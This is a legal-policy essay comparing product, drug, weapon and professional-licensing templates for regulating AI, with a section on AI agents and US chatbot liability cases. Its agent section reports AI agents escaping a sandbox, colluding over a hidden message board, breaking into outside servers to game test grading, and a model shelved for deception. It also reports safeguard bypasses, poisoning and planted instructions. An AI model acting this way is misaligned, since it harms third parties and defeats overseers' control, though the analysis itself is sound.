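# Product, Drug, Weapon or Professional: Choosing a Legal Template for Regulating AI

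## What the four legal templates are and how lawmakers choose among them

Lawmakers and judges who deal with artificial intelligence (AI) usually start from law developed for something else. Four bodies of law come up repeatedly: those for consumer products, controlled drugs, weapons and the licensed professions. The choice among them has large effects because each puts duties on different people at different times and gives injured people different remedies.

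Different legal templates can lead to very different results for a chatbot such as ChatGPT. If ChatGPT is a consumer product, its American maker, OpenAI, must pay people injured by a flaw in it. Facing three lawsuits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI told a federal court that ChatGPT cannot count as a product, much less a defective one, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

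If lawmakers treat a chatbot more like a habit-forming drug, the state decides who may have it and in what form. The Addictive Design Act, a bill before the US Congress, somewhat resembles this approach. It would bar companies from offering minors chatbots with features that foster emotional dependence or compulsive use, according to IANS in *US bill targets addictive AI chatbots* (2026).

If the law treats ChatGPT as a weapon, the government controls who may hold it, copy it or send it abroad, even if it hasn't hurt anyone yet. Florida's attorney general has moved slightly toward this template. In September 2026 he asked a state court to restrict ChatGPT, citing harm to minors and incidents in which OpenAI's systems hacked into outside servers and government websites, sometimes without the company's knowledge (Sutton, 2026, *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT*).

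If the law treats ChatGPT as an unlicensed adviser, a court can order OpenAI to stop it from giving the advice. One lawsuit accuses OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*. Seven US states have banned AI therapy chatbots, according to Ruder's *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (2026).

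### Templates, triggers and remedies

A legal template is an existing body of law that lawmakers or judges use as the pattern for regulating something new. It includes triggers (the events that make the law apply), duties (what someone must then do) and remedies (what follows if they fail).

Legal triggers from other fields are hard to apply to AI. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gains power over a medicine when a company markets it. The AI Now Institute's *Establishing a Regulatory Perimeter* points out that nobody has settled what the equivalent event is for AI. If building a system for internal use triggered regulation, a retailer such as Walmart would count as an AI company.

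*Models of Law and Regulation for AI* (Petit and De Cooman, 2020) compares lawmakers to a tailor dressing a visitor from another planet. The tailor can offer a ready-made suit in a human size, which represents existing law, or make one to measure, which represents a wholly new branch of law. A template is like a ready-made suit with alterations, and most of the argument is about how far existing law can be altered to fit AI.

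An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from instructions written by a programmer. Training produces a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, and anyone who has a copy can run and alter the model. The developer is the organisation that trains the model. The deployer is the organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, such as a bank that answers customers with a chatbot it rents from a developer.

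Law can act on developers and deployers before harm occurs, through *ex ante* rules, or afterwards, through *ex post* remedies. *Ex ante* rules set out what people must do or prove in advance. The typical example is a licence, an official permission without which an activity is unlawful. *Ex post* remedies make someone pay for the harm or put it right.

A state can enforce a licensing law before anyone is harmed. Under Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act, for example, a court can stop an unlicensed person from practising even if there is no proof that anyone has been injured. The state invoked the Act in May 2026 against Character Technologies, a company whose users create chatbot characters. One character claimed to be a psychiatrist and gave a state investigator an invalid licence number, according to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint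 in Equity* (2026).

Where the remedy is payment, lawmakers have to decide whether liability depends on carelessness. Under negligence, the injured person must prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the defendant can be liable despite taking reasonable care, although product law normally still requires proof of a defect in the product's manufacture, design or warnings.

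Two bills pending in New Jersey differ on whether reasonable care is a defence. Bill A5607 would treat chatbots as consumer products and make providers liable for injuries to users even if the providers had taken all reasonable care. Bill A5090 would fine generative AI platforms $20,000 for each failure to prevent certain harmful conduct, but a company that had made reasonable efforts would have a defence. Giella (2026) writes in *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* that A5607 would also cover businesses that merely make a chatbot available, so deployers would face liability along with developers.

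### Four ordinary examples and two questions

A toaster is the clearest example of the product template. Anyone may buy and use one without a licence. If bad wiring sets the kitchen on fire, the manufacturer is liable, whether the fault was in the design or the manufacturing. A toaster that is safe when it leaves the factory should stay about that safe, apart from wear.

An opioid painkiller made without defects can still seriously harm the person who takes it, because tolerance and dependence develop over weeks of use. Another danger is diversion, the movement of a controlled item from permitted users to forbidden ones. Drug law therefore requires evidence before sale, and then sorts dangerous drugs into legal classes (scheduling) that determine who may make, supply, hold and study them.

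Enriched uranium has a higher share than natural uranium of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Uranium enriched to a few per cent fuels power stations, while uranium enriched to around 90 per cent can be used in a bomb. Governments worry about who has it and what they intend to do with it more than about flaws in the metal. The danger spreads with each new holder, and waiting does not reduce it because the isotope's half-life is about 700 million years. Governments therefore use export controls, which require a government licence to send an item abroad, and treaties with inspections.

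A doctor's judgement can harm a patient even when no dangerous object is involved. The doctor may make a wrong diagnosis or choose a treatment that benefits their income more than the patient. Training and supervision reduce this risk, but it rises again when skills become outdated. The state therefore examines doctors before they start practising, limits what their licence allows, and leaves a board to discipline those who fail to meet professional standards.

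These bodies of law rest on assumptions about where harm begins and whether the danger stays fixed, grows, spreads or fades.

| Template | Where harm begins | How danger changes | Who carries the main duties | Main tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product (toaster) | A defect in the thing | Mostly fixed at sale | Maker and sellers | Compensation, recall |
| Drug (opioid) | The substance's effect on the user | Grows with use; spreads by diversion | Maker, prescriber, pharmacist | Approval before sale, scheduling |
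| Weapon (enriched uranium) | A hostile or careless holder | Spreads with each new holder; barely fades | Holders, exporters and states | Export controls, treaties, inspection |
| Professional (doctor) | A person's poor or disloyal judgement | Fades with training; returns as skills lapse | The practitioner | Licence, supervision, discipline |

The answer about harm determines who has to act, and the answer about danger determines when. If danger is fixed at the moment of sale, one good test before then is enough. If it grows with use, someone has to keep monitoring after the sale. If it spreads by copying, the only easy time to intervene is before the first copy is released, and a later compensation claim recovers money but not the copy. A template with the wrong assumption about timing can impose a sensible duty on the right company too late to do any good. That risk is greatest with AI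 agents, which pursue a goal over many steps without a person approving each one.

### How analogies shape the choice

The choice of template often begins with a casual comparison. At a US Senate hearing in 2023, a senator suggested the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a model for AI, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "a great analogy". Another witness, the AI researcher Gary Marcus, preferred the licensing of new drugs. Reason's *OpenAI Chief Sam Altman Wants an FDA-Style Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, an opinion piece opposing both models, objected that the commission had nearly killed nuclear power and that a new drug takes 12 to 15 years to reach a patient. These objections concern the burdens the two agencies impose, and don't address whether AI resembles a reactor or a drug. Carpenter (2024), in an essay on approval regulation for advanced AI, complained that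 "FDA-like" proposals had so far relied on "vague metaphors", which he found understandable early in a public debate but undesirable later.

The fullest survey of such comparisons is *AI is Like…*, by Matthijs Maas of the Institute for Law & AI. It collects 55 analogies and sorts them by what they describe: what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what it is for, and what side effects it has. Three of the four templates clearly appear among them. The survey links "product" to procurement and safety rules, "weapon" to proliferation and traceability, and "adviser" to confidentiality and duties of loyalty. None of the analogies treats AI as a controlled drug. The closest are steroids, which describe AI's effect on a worker's output, and a toxin in the information environment.

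Maas argues that analogies have effects at five stages, most of them well before a case reaches a judge. They first influence what people invent. Some scholars credit the phrase "computer on wheels" with keeping engineers and investors committed to electric cars after General Motors cancelled its early model. Analogies also influence which subjects researchers take up, and then which problems reach the political agenda. Campaigners won bans on blinding lasers and antipersonnel mines partly by emphasizing the injuries they cause, an approach that has worked less well against "killer robots". When officials start drafting policy, analogies steer them towards some tools and away from others. Maas's example is the word "product", which steers them towards product-safety law and away from risks that arise during development, or from harms to fundamental rights that don't fit the model of a consumer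 complaint. Finally, analogies affect legislation and court decisions. International lawyers have compared autonomous weapons to ordinary weapons, combatants, child soldiers and animals used in war, and each comparison has different consequences for whether the weapons are lawful.

These effects may be modest among the general public. Maas cites a 2011 experiment in which people who read about crime as a "beast" favoured policing and punishment, while people who read about it as a "virus" leaned more towards public-health measures. But even in the virus group, a majority chose law and order.

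Unlike lawmakers, judges must often choose between only two categories. Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act shields online services from liability for what other people post. The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy* explains that a chatbot's maker is probably protected if judges liken the chatbot to a search engine, but is responsible for its output if they liken it to an author of content. Labeling AI a service can also affect more than strict liability. Patricia Williams, a law professor interviewed by Northeastern University, notes that civil rights and fairness laws can govern services in ways that do not apply to a product that broke.

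Lawyers have reasonable grounds for working this way. Stretching an existing law is easier than passing a new one, and it avoids reopening agreements that took years to negotiate, which matters most with treaties. People also understand the result. An AI consultant told Giella that a customer who gets bad advice from a chatbot wants to know who is responsible, and product law provides a familiar answer.

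Choosing a template by resemblance is difficult when courts cannot say which resemblances matter. Mark Geistfeld of New York University makes this criticism of the product cases in an abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Geistfeld on When Information Functions as a Product* (2026). He argues that courts ask whether an AI system's output works like a tangible thing without explaining why tangibility should matter. An AI companion that allegedly drew a teenager into a fatal dependency then looks the same as a program that writes short stories, since both produce only words. Geistfeld would instead ask what tangibility stood for in the older cases. Part of his answer is that one can judge a toaster by examining it, without asking how carefully the company behaved. In his view, a companion marketed to teenagers passes that test because its marketing implies that its conversations are reasonably safe,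 and one can check whether they are, whereas fiction carries no such promise. This is a better way to borrow a legal rule than looking for resemblances, because it starts from the rule's purpose.

Maas adds that a law aimed at a particular artefact can fail over time, because it works only while the artefact remains a good proxy for what worries the legislature. US export controls of the 1990s, for example, set thresholds for "high-performance computers" without allowing for improvements in computers. Maas would have lawmakers ask what each metaphor hides, what alternatives were available, and which agency gains power if it is adopted, rather than search for the correct metaphor.

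According to Rutgers' summary, Ellen Goodman's "Regulatory Analogies, LLMs, and Generative AI", in the journal *Critical AI*, compares four proposals for regulating AI. One would regulate it like nuclear weapons, because of catastrophic risk; another like consumer products, because of various risks to users; a third like pharmaceuticals, with heavy scrutiny before release; and a fourth like pollution, which the law controls with a variety of tools. Goodman finds limits in each and expects AI law to borrow from many precedents without committing to one.

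Pollution differs from the other templates because it reaches people who never bought or chose anything. An article in Just Security makes this point by comparing AI to plastics, which people can no longer avoid. New Jersey's bill A5607 already combines templates. It would classify chatbots as products and also stop providers from presenting a chatbot's output as professional advice, which is a concern of licensing law.

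### Regulating by use instead of likeness

Some critics think lawmakers are wrong to look for something that AI resembles. Arkoudas, in *AI Risks vs the Risks of Plain Bad Code*, argues that regulating all AI together makes as little sense as regulating all software together. Governments regulate software industry by industry, with rules for the problems of each domain, as they do for the software that controls nuclear reactors. On this view, a chatbot that plans a dinner needs no special law, while one that suggests a drug dose belongs under medical law.

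*Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) offers a more developed alternative, in which lawmakers first name the harm and then find the actor best placed to prevent it, anywhere along the chain from chip makers through developers and deployers to users. In 2025, American state legislators introduced over 1,200 AI bills and enacted almost 150, on subjects as different as deepfakes, biased hiring software and rogue AI. The paper warns that rules become blunter the further up the chain they apply, which is a reason for caution about any template that puts all the responsibility on the developer.

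These critics can point to many examples of careless borrowing. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety and finds that many copy age checks, content restrictions and blanket bans from social media, where Ambrose thinks they were already ineffective. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) goes further and disputes that rapid technical change calls for similarly rapid lawmaking.

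Regulation by use works best where the use is known in advance and a hospital, bank or employer is responsible for it. It works less well for a general-purpose model, because the developer cannot list the model's uses at release and a criminal who runs a copy of the weights answers to no industry regulator. Bryson (2021) points out that governments would still have to regulate nuclear weapons however much clean electricity safe reactors produced. Similarly, the good uses of AI do not remove the need to regulate harmful ones, and rules written for the good uses may never reach the people responsible for the harm.

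A legislature that starts from the harm still borrows from other fields. After identifying the harm and the actor, it must still decide whether to require a licence, impose liability, restrict exports or negotiate a treaty. Everything known about how those tools perform comes from the fields that already use them.

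## How AI agents cause harm and how the danger changes after release

AI agents do not easily fit any legal template's assumptions about harm and danger, because different people control different parts of an agent and most of those parts can change after release.

### How an agent works

An AI agent is a model inside a program that runs it repeatedly. Suppose a company uses one to arrange travel to a conference. The program gives the model the company's standing instructions, an employee's request and a list of tools, such as web search, email and a payment account. The model produces text that names a tool and what to do with it. The program carries out that step, adds the result to the text and runs the model again. This loop continues until the model signals that the task is finished or the program reaches a limit.

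An agent's memory is saved text. *Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) explains that the model's weights normally stay fixed while the agent works, and that the program fetches old notes from a database and adds them to the model's input. Osmond and Jego consider a text generator an agent when the program can act on the model's output without anyone having to confirm it. A mistake that a reader could ignore in a chatbot's reply may therefore lead an agent to make a payment.

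The idea that agency comes in degrees is older than most of these systems. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, declined to draw a line between agents and other software. They listed four characteristics that increase a system's agency, especially in combination:

- Underspecification is the degree to which the system can reach a goal without instructions on how to reach it.
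- Directness of impact is the degree to which its actions affect the world without a person stepping in.
- Goal-directedness is the degree to which it acts as if its makers had built it to achieve a particular measurable objective.
- Long-term planning is the degree to which its decisions depend on one another over time, or rest on predictions about the distant future.

Chan and colleagues illustrate agency with a literature review. With a search engine, the researcher still chooses the queries, reads the papers and writes the notes. A system that needs only the topic and compiles the review by itself has more agency, even though the task is the same. Factory robots can work for long periods without an operator, but Chan and colleagues say the robots lack agency, because they affect only what they are making.

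Osmond and Jego argue that a system either has the loop or doesn't, and that adding it changes the kind of system. They are right about the loop, but we can infer little from it about how much damage an agent can do. An agent that can read a calendar for ten steps has the same basic loop as one that works overnight with a company's passwords. The four characteristics help distinguish the two.

### The OpenAI incidents of July 2026

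American reports that an OpenAI model "escaped" in the summer of 2026 could refer to either of two events. On 20 July, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused an unreleased model that got out of its sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. The next day it disclosed a much larger incident, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

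OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) is the fullest first-hand account of the larger event. OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack software, and had set most of the agents to work separately and without internet access. The agents nevertheless left messages for one another in a shared internal service, reached the internet, and broke into outside systems while looking for answers to their test questions. At Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, they ran code on dozens of servers and took login credentials and a limited amount of private data. They also gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. "Escape" here means that agents reached systems they should not have. OpenAI's account doesn't describe a model copying its weights elsewhere.

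OpenAI had several chances to stop this. One of its teams noticed the messages and the internet access in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call let the evaluation continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July the agents' activity knocked out the shared service. OpenAI rebuilt it, which wiped the messages, but those leading the response did not realise what the messages had been for. By 8 July the agents had a new message board, and within days they had broken into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI had traced it to its own agents. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face later published a 23-page report, to which OpenAI contributed.

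Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. A law that applies only once a company sells something would not have covered it.

### Six origins of harm

Harm from an AI agent can begin with the developer's design, the deployer's setup, a user's misuse, an outsider's interference, the agent's own choice of how to pursue its goal, or interactions among many agents. The Hugging Face incident is evidence about most of these.

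A developer can accidentally train a model to behave badly. In reinforcement learning, the developer trains a model by rewarding it for success at tasks, and sometimes the model earns the reward by cheating. OpenAI found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run used to produce the main model, and that training had then reinforced it. The agents also rarely gave up. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

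Sometimes a developer catches such a problem before release. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It had planned to launch the model in October and expected it to be much better at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). But the model did badly on alignment tests, which check whether a system acts as its developers intend. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it was more likely than earlier models to deceive and to go beyond what it was supposed to do. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, agreed with the decision but objected that it should not have been left to a private company.

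The deployer's set-up can matter as much as the training. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI was both developer and deployer, and it ran the agents without many of the protections its customers get. It later tested how often a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure during the same kind of evaluation. Adding the instructions and software used with the model in ChatGPT could cut the rate more than a hundredfold, a difference that is hard to explain by anything except the set-up. OpenAI also estimates, with the benefit of hindsight, that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

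Users can misuse an agent that works as intended. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, found in late 2026 that two OpenAI models could break into a well-protected simulated company network when given only a general goal. OpenAI normally limits such help and vets people who want fewer restrictions. Such limits do not always hold. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated method of bypassing the safeguards on even the best-defended systems.

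An outsider can interfere with an agent that someone else is using honestly. They can plant material in the data a model learns from, which research by AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute suggested in 2025 may be easier than experts had believed. They can also plant instructions where a working agent will read them. The July agents were vulnerable to this. One hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because nobody had authorised it. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the hesitant agent treated the message as permission. An outsider who could write to that board might have had the same influence.

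An agent may also choose a harmful way to do a legitimate task. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AISI, 2026) describes a test in which the model's only instruction was to complete a cybersecurity evaluation. It sometimes attacked the makers of software that others rely on, which was not part of the task. It did so in 29.2 per cent of the simulations, more often than two earlier OpenAI models (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). AISI simulated every action and had switched off the filters meant to block such attacks, so the figure doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary use. However, during one of AISI's routine evaluations, agents acted against real people and organisations without permission.

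This origin overlaps with the developer's design, since training shapes what a model tends to do, but design doesn't determine every choice. Some agents that read the same message board in July joined the intrusion, while others called it unethical and left. The means can also be pointless. Most of the agents already had the answer to their exercise but wrongly believed that the grading software would also check how they had found it. They kept attacking Hugging Face for days with no effect on their scores.

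Finally, agents working together can do things that none of them would have done alone. In July, the agents divided up the work: some looked for weaknesses, some looked for passwords, and others coordinated. They pooled the computing power of separate test runs and picked up where others had stopped. Some dropped their own tasks and began gathering access that might be useful to the group. OpenAI thinks this began when training for authorised teamwork carried over into tasks that agents were supposed to do alone. A test of a single agent could easily miss this behaviour.

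One event can therefore have several origins. OpenAI's training, its weak monitoring, the agents' choices and their cooperation all contributed to the breach, and changing any one of them might have prevented or limited it.

### The AI Security Institute's hardest network

AISI measures hacking ability partly with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must get through by itself. Its results show how quickly a judgement about danger can go out of date. Before April 2025 no model could complete AISI's expert-level tasks, which test single skills. A year later AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small company network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. The model succeeded in three of ten attempts.

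AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with a security firm and advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. It simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Unlike The Last Ones, which was weakly defended and had a deliberate way in, Zero Energy follows many standard defensive practices and has no planted route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that two of the three models tested solved the range in every run they completed. The times and costs below come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

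| Model | Range | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. An infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. AISI thinks GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out in July, might have succeeded with more time or different prompting.

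The conditions favoured the models in some ways. AISI switched off their cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what the public could do with the released versions. Zero Energy has automatic defences but no security staff watching for intruders. A set-up error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended, although they had no login details. Other conditions made the task harder. The models had no internet access, and the small network gave them fewer ways in. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI regards the result as a lower bound on what the models can do.

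The test therefore can't show whether either model could get past an alert security team. It gives stronger evidence about the pace of change, because all three OpenAI models attempted the same range. AISI had expected Zero Energy to remain difficult for some time, but the models solved it the first time it was used. The institute has repeatedly raised its forecasts in 2026. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber tasks that leading models could reliably complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, and later models exceeded that trend too.

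### What changes after release

An AI agent's danger changes most obviously when its developer updates it. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and the newer model needed well under half the time and money to get through Zero Energy. Tests of GPT-6.1 Astra showed that an update can also make a model less trustworthy. Safety evidence about one version is therefore weak evidence about the next, even when the update is minor.

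Anyone who has a model's weights can change the model by fine-tuning it. Developers sometimes leave dangerous material out of the training data to make a model safer. In October 2026 AISI reported that this worked well for openly available protein models, but that fine-tuning might undo the protection.

New tools can make an agent more dangerous even if its model doesn't change. Osmond and Jego point out that a small, old model with permission to alter a live database has more agency than the most advanced model that only writes text. A deployer can quickly grant such permission long after the developer has finished testing.

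Stored memory can also change an agent's behaviour while its weights stay the same. In the Hugging Face incident, the message board served as shared memory, and an agent that read it picked up discoveries and goals it did not have when its task began. Deleting the memory helped only until the agents built another.

Anyone can download an open-weight model, and once it has been copied, its developer no longer controls it. AISI found in 2026 that two leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. Open models also reached that level at a fraction of the cost, according to The Decoder. If the gap holds, restricting access to a closed model delays the spread of its abilities by months. But AISI does not know whether open models will match the large gains that closed models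 have made since April 2026.

Cheaper computing lets agents run for longer on the same budget, and agents can do more when they run for longer. AISI has found that models show more ability in tests that allow them more computing. The agents behind the July incident also used unusually large amounts of it. If a model fails a test with a $100 budget, the same model may pass once $100 buys five times as much computing.

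Attackers also adapt, since they can study a released system's safeguards for as long as they like and share any way they find around them. But defenders learn too. OpenAI reported one of the flaws its agents had used to the affected software's maker, and it launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter limits on risky cybersecurity help. The danger can therefore rise or fall after release, and a single test beforehand can't show which will happen.

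### What legal definitions miss

No major treaty or statute contains a widely accepted, binding definition of an AI agent, according to Osmond and Jego. They compared eleven descriptions, most of them from governments and international bodies, with the technical documents of six developers. Many of the descriptions depend on features that have little to do with how much harm an agent can cause.

Two European documents, one from the European Commission and one from the EU's data protection supervisor, use the term "agentic AI" only for several agents working together, which leaves out a single agent, even one with a bank account. The G7's principles are aimed at the most advanced models, so they can miss an older model connected to powerful tools. Guidance from the Australian state of New South Wales describes agents as learning continuously, although a typical agent's weights don't change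 while it works.

The EU's AI Act relies on a system's intended purpose and on misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee, but an agent works out its own steps as it goes. The Act also distinguishes the provider, its term for the developer, from the deployer. Osmond and Jego argue that this distinction fails when a deployer puts an open-weight model in a loop and connects it to a live database. The deployer has then created much of the danger, and in their view the Act's definitions do not make clear who is responsible for the result.

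Osmond and Jego would have regulators look at things an inspector can check, such as an agent's instructions, its permissions and the barriers that contain it. This would cover the deployer's set-up and the addition of new tools much better than the current definitions do. But their March 2026 claim that these settings strictly bound what an agent does goes too far. Four months later, OpenAI's agents used previously unknown flaws to escape a sandbox that the company had tested. An inspector who read their permissions would have recorded that they had no internet access.

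Osmond and Jego's criticism of memory is also too strong. Saved text changed what the July agents did, even though it may not be learning in the technical sense. Their proposed definition describes a system that perceives, plans and acts "with minimal human intervention", which brings back both the mental vocabulary and the question of degree that they want to remove from the law.

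## Product liability: suing the maker over a defect

Product liability law lets a person injured by a defective product claim compensation from its manufacturer. Courts can apply it to AI without a new statute, and American judges have begun to do so.

### The steps of a claim

Details vary between American states, but a claimant normally has to show that the thing was a product, that it was defective when it left the maker, and that the defect caused the injury. The maker can then raise defences.

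The claimant must first show that the defective item is a product. A toaster clearly is, but with software this question takes up much of the argument. If software isn't a product, the claimant can still sue for negligence, but not under strict product liability.

Epstein Becker Green, an American law firm, describes three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, such as a badly fitted wire in one toaster. A design defect, such as the lack of an automatic cut-off, affects every toaster of that model. A warning defect is a failure to tell users about a danger the maker knew or should have known about.

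AI blurs the line between manufacturing and design defects. Copies of a model's weights are identical, so a single copy is rarely defective on its own. But a model can behave in ways its developer never intended, as happened at OpenAI after training rewarded cheating. Such behavior resembles a manufacturing defect because it departs from the developer's plan, but it also resembles a design defect because every copy shares it. The label matters because someone who proves a manufacturing defect doesn't have to show that a safer design existed.

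Courts use two main tests for design defects. Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect in normal or foreseeable use. Under the risk-utility test, it is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits, given what a safer design would have cost. California lets claimants use either test, and under the risk-utility test the manufacturer must prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. Many other states require the claimant to identify a reasonable alternative design, meaning a safer version that the maker could practically have sold.

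The consumer-expectation test works well for a toaster that catches fire, because everyone expects toasters not to. But few people have settled expectations of an AI agent with access to a company's email and bank account. Low expectations could even protect a bad product. Once users expect chatbots to invent facts, one that does so is no more dangerous than they expect, so it could pass the test.

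Next, the claimant must show that the defect caused the injury. This is harder when a chatbot's alleged effect builds up over months in someone who may have had other problems, or when an agent's mistake results partly from its deployer's instructions.

The maker may still escape or reduce liability by arguing that the claimant misused the product in a way the maker could not have foreseen, that someone altered the product after sale, or that nobody could have known of the danger at the time. American courts generally refuse product-liability damages for purely financial loss, so a company whose AI agent buys 400 unwanted plane tickets would usually have to rely on its contract.

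### A worked risk-utility calculation

Suppose a chatbot has 10 million users, and each year it causes a grave harm to three in every million. A safeguard costing $2 million a year would cut that to one in a million. A court values each harm at $10 million. The safeguard would reduce the number of harms from 30 a year to 10:

10 million users × (3 − 1) harms per million × $10 million per harm = $200 million of loss avoided each year

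The company left out a $2 million safeguard that would have avoided $200 million of loss, so its design fails the test by a wide margin. Any one of these numbers could be far off without changing the result. The safeguard's benefits would still equal its cost if it prevented only one grave harm every five years, or if the average harm cost only $100,000. The safeguard might also make the chatbot less useful, for example by blocking innocent requests, but that loss would have to exceed $19.80 per user per year to change the result.

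The developer of an agent that accepts open-ended tasks knows much less when it makes the sale.

| Number in the example | What the agent's developer can know at sale |
|---|---|
| Safeguard costs $2 million | Engineering costs, fairly well; lost usefulness, only roughly |
| 10 million users | A forecast, and a poor measure of exposure, since one user can run thousands of tasks |
| 3 harms per million | Unknown, because it depends on the tasks, tools and permissions that others add |
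| 1 harm per million with the safeguard | Unknown, because it also depends on whether attackers or the agent get around the safeguard |
| $10 million per harm | Unknown, because the harm could be a wrong hotel booking or a hospital network shutdown |

Testing can't easily fill these gaps. Even if the tasks never changed, a developer would need about three million user-years of testing without one grave harm to be 95 per cent confident that the rate was below one per million users a year. That estimate would apply only to customers who used the agent as the testers had.

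At trial, the court will have better figures on the risk than the developer had at the time of sale. Courts usually judge a design by the risks that were foreseeable at that time, but a risk can be foreseeable even when its precise rate is unknown. After the July 2026 incidents, a developer would struggle to argue that nobody could foresee an agent breaking into another company's servers. It could still dispute how often this would happen, and therefore how much it should have spent on prevention.

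### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The best-known American ruling on chatbots as products concerns Character.AI, an app for conversations with AI-generated characters. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, used it to talk to a character based on Daenerys from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleged that he became addicted to the app and that his mental health declined. He died by suicide less than a year after he started using it. According to Quimbee's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a therapist who didn't know about the app had attributed his problems to social media. A defendant could have used that diagnosis to dispute causation.

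Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google. The defendants asked the federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that the app's output was speech protected by the First Amendment and that the app was a service, not a product. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. At this stage a judge assumes that the facts alleged in the complaint are true and decides only whether they would support a legal claim.

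Conway held that the app was a product insofar as the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas expressed in it. *Is an AI Chatbot a “Product”?* (Edwards, Saxon and Harmon, 2025) lists the alleged defects: the characters imitated human mannerisms, and the app did not confirm users' ages and gave them no way to exclude indecent content or report problems. The conversations may have done the harm, but in the court's view they "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". Google had to stay in the case as a possible component maker because it had allegedly contributed technology and infrastructure on which the app depended.

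The ruling on speech was provisional. The defence had failed "at least for now", according to *In lawsuit over teen’s death, judge rejects arguments* (Payne, 2025). Conway wrote that she was "not prepared to hold that Character.AI's output is speech", because the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count as speech.

The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, wanted an appeal court to decide the question immediately. Its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) warned that early rulings on a new medium can shape the law for a long time. Conway refused permission for an early appeal in July 2025, and the parties settled in January 2026. No jury decided whether the app was defective or had caused the death, and no appeal court reviewed the ruling.

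Lawyers therefore describe Conway's ruling differently. McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) write in *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law* that the court found the platform to be a product, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* treats whether it is one as an open question. Conway did decide that question, but only for design claims and on untested facts. Her ruling may persuade other trial judges but does not bind them.

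### The cases since Garcia

A young woman who said she became addicted to social media as a child sued Meta and YouTube, claiming that its design had harmed her. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found both companies negligent, awarded her $3 million and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. Her lawyers focused on design features such as autoplay because Section 230 shields platforms from claims over what other people post. The judge refused a new trial in June and both companies appealed in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

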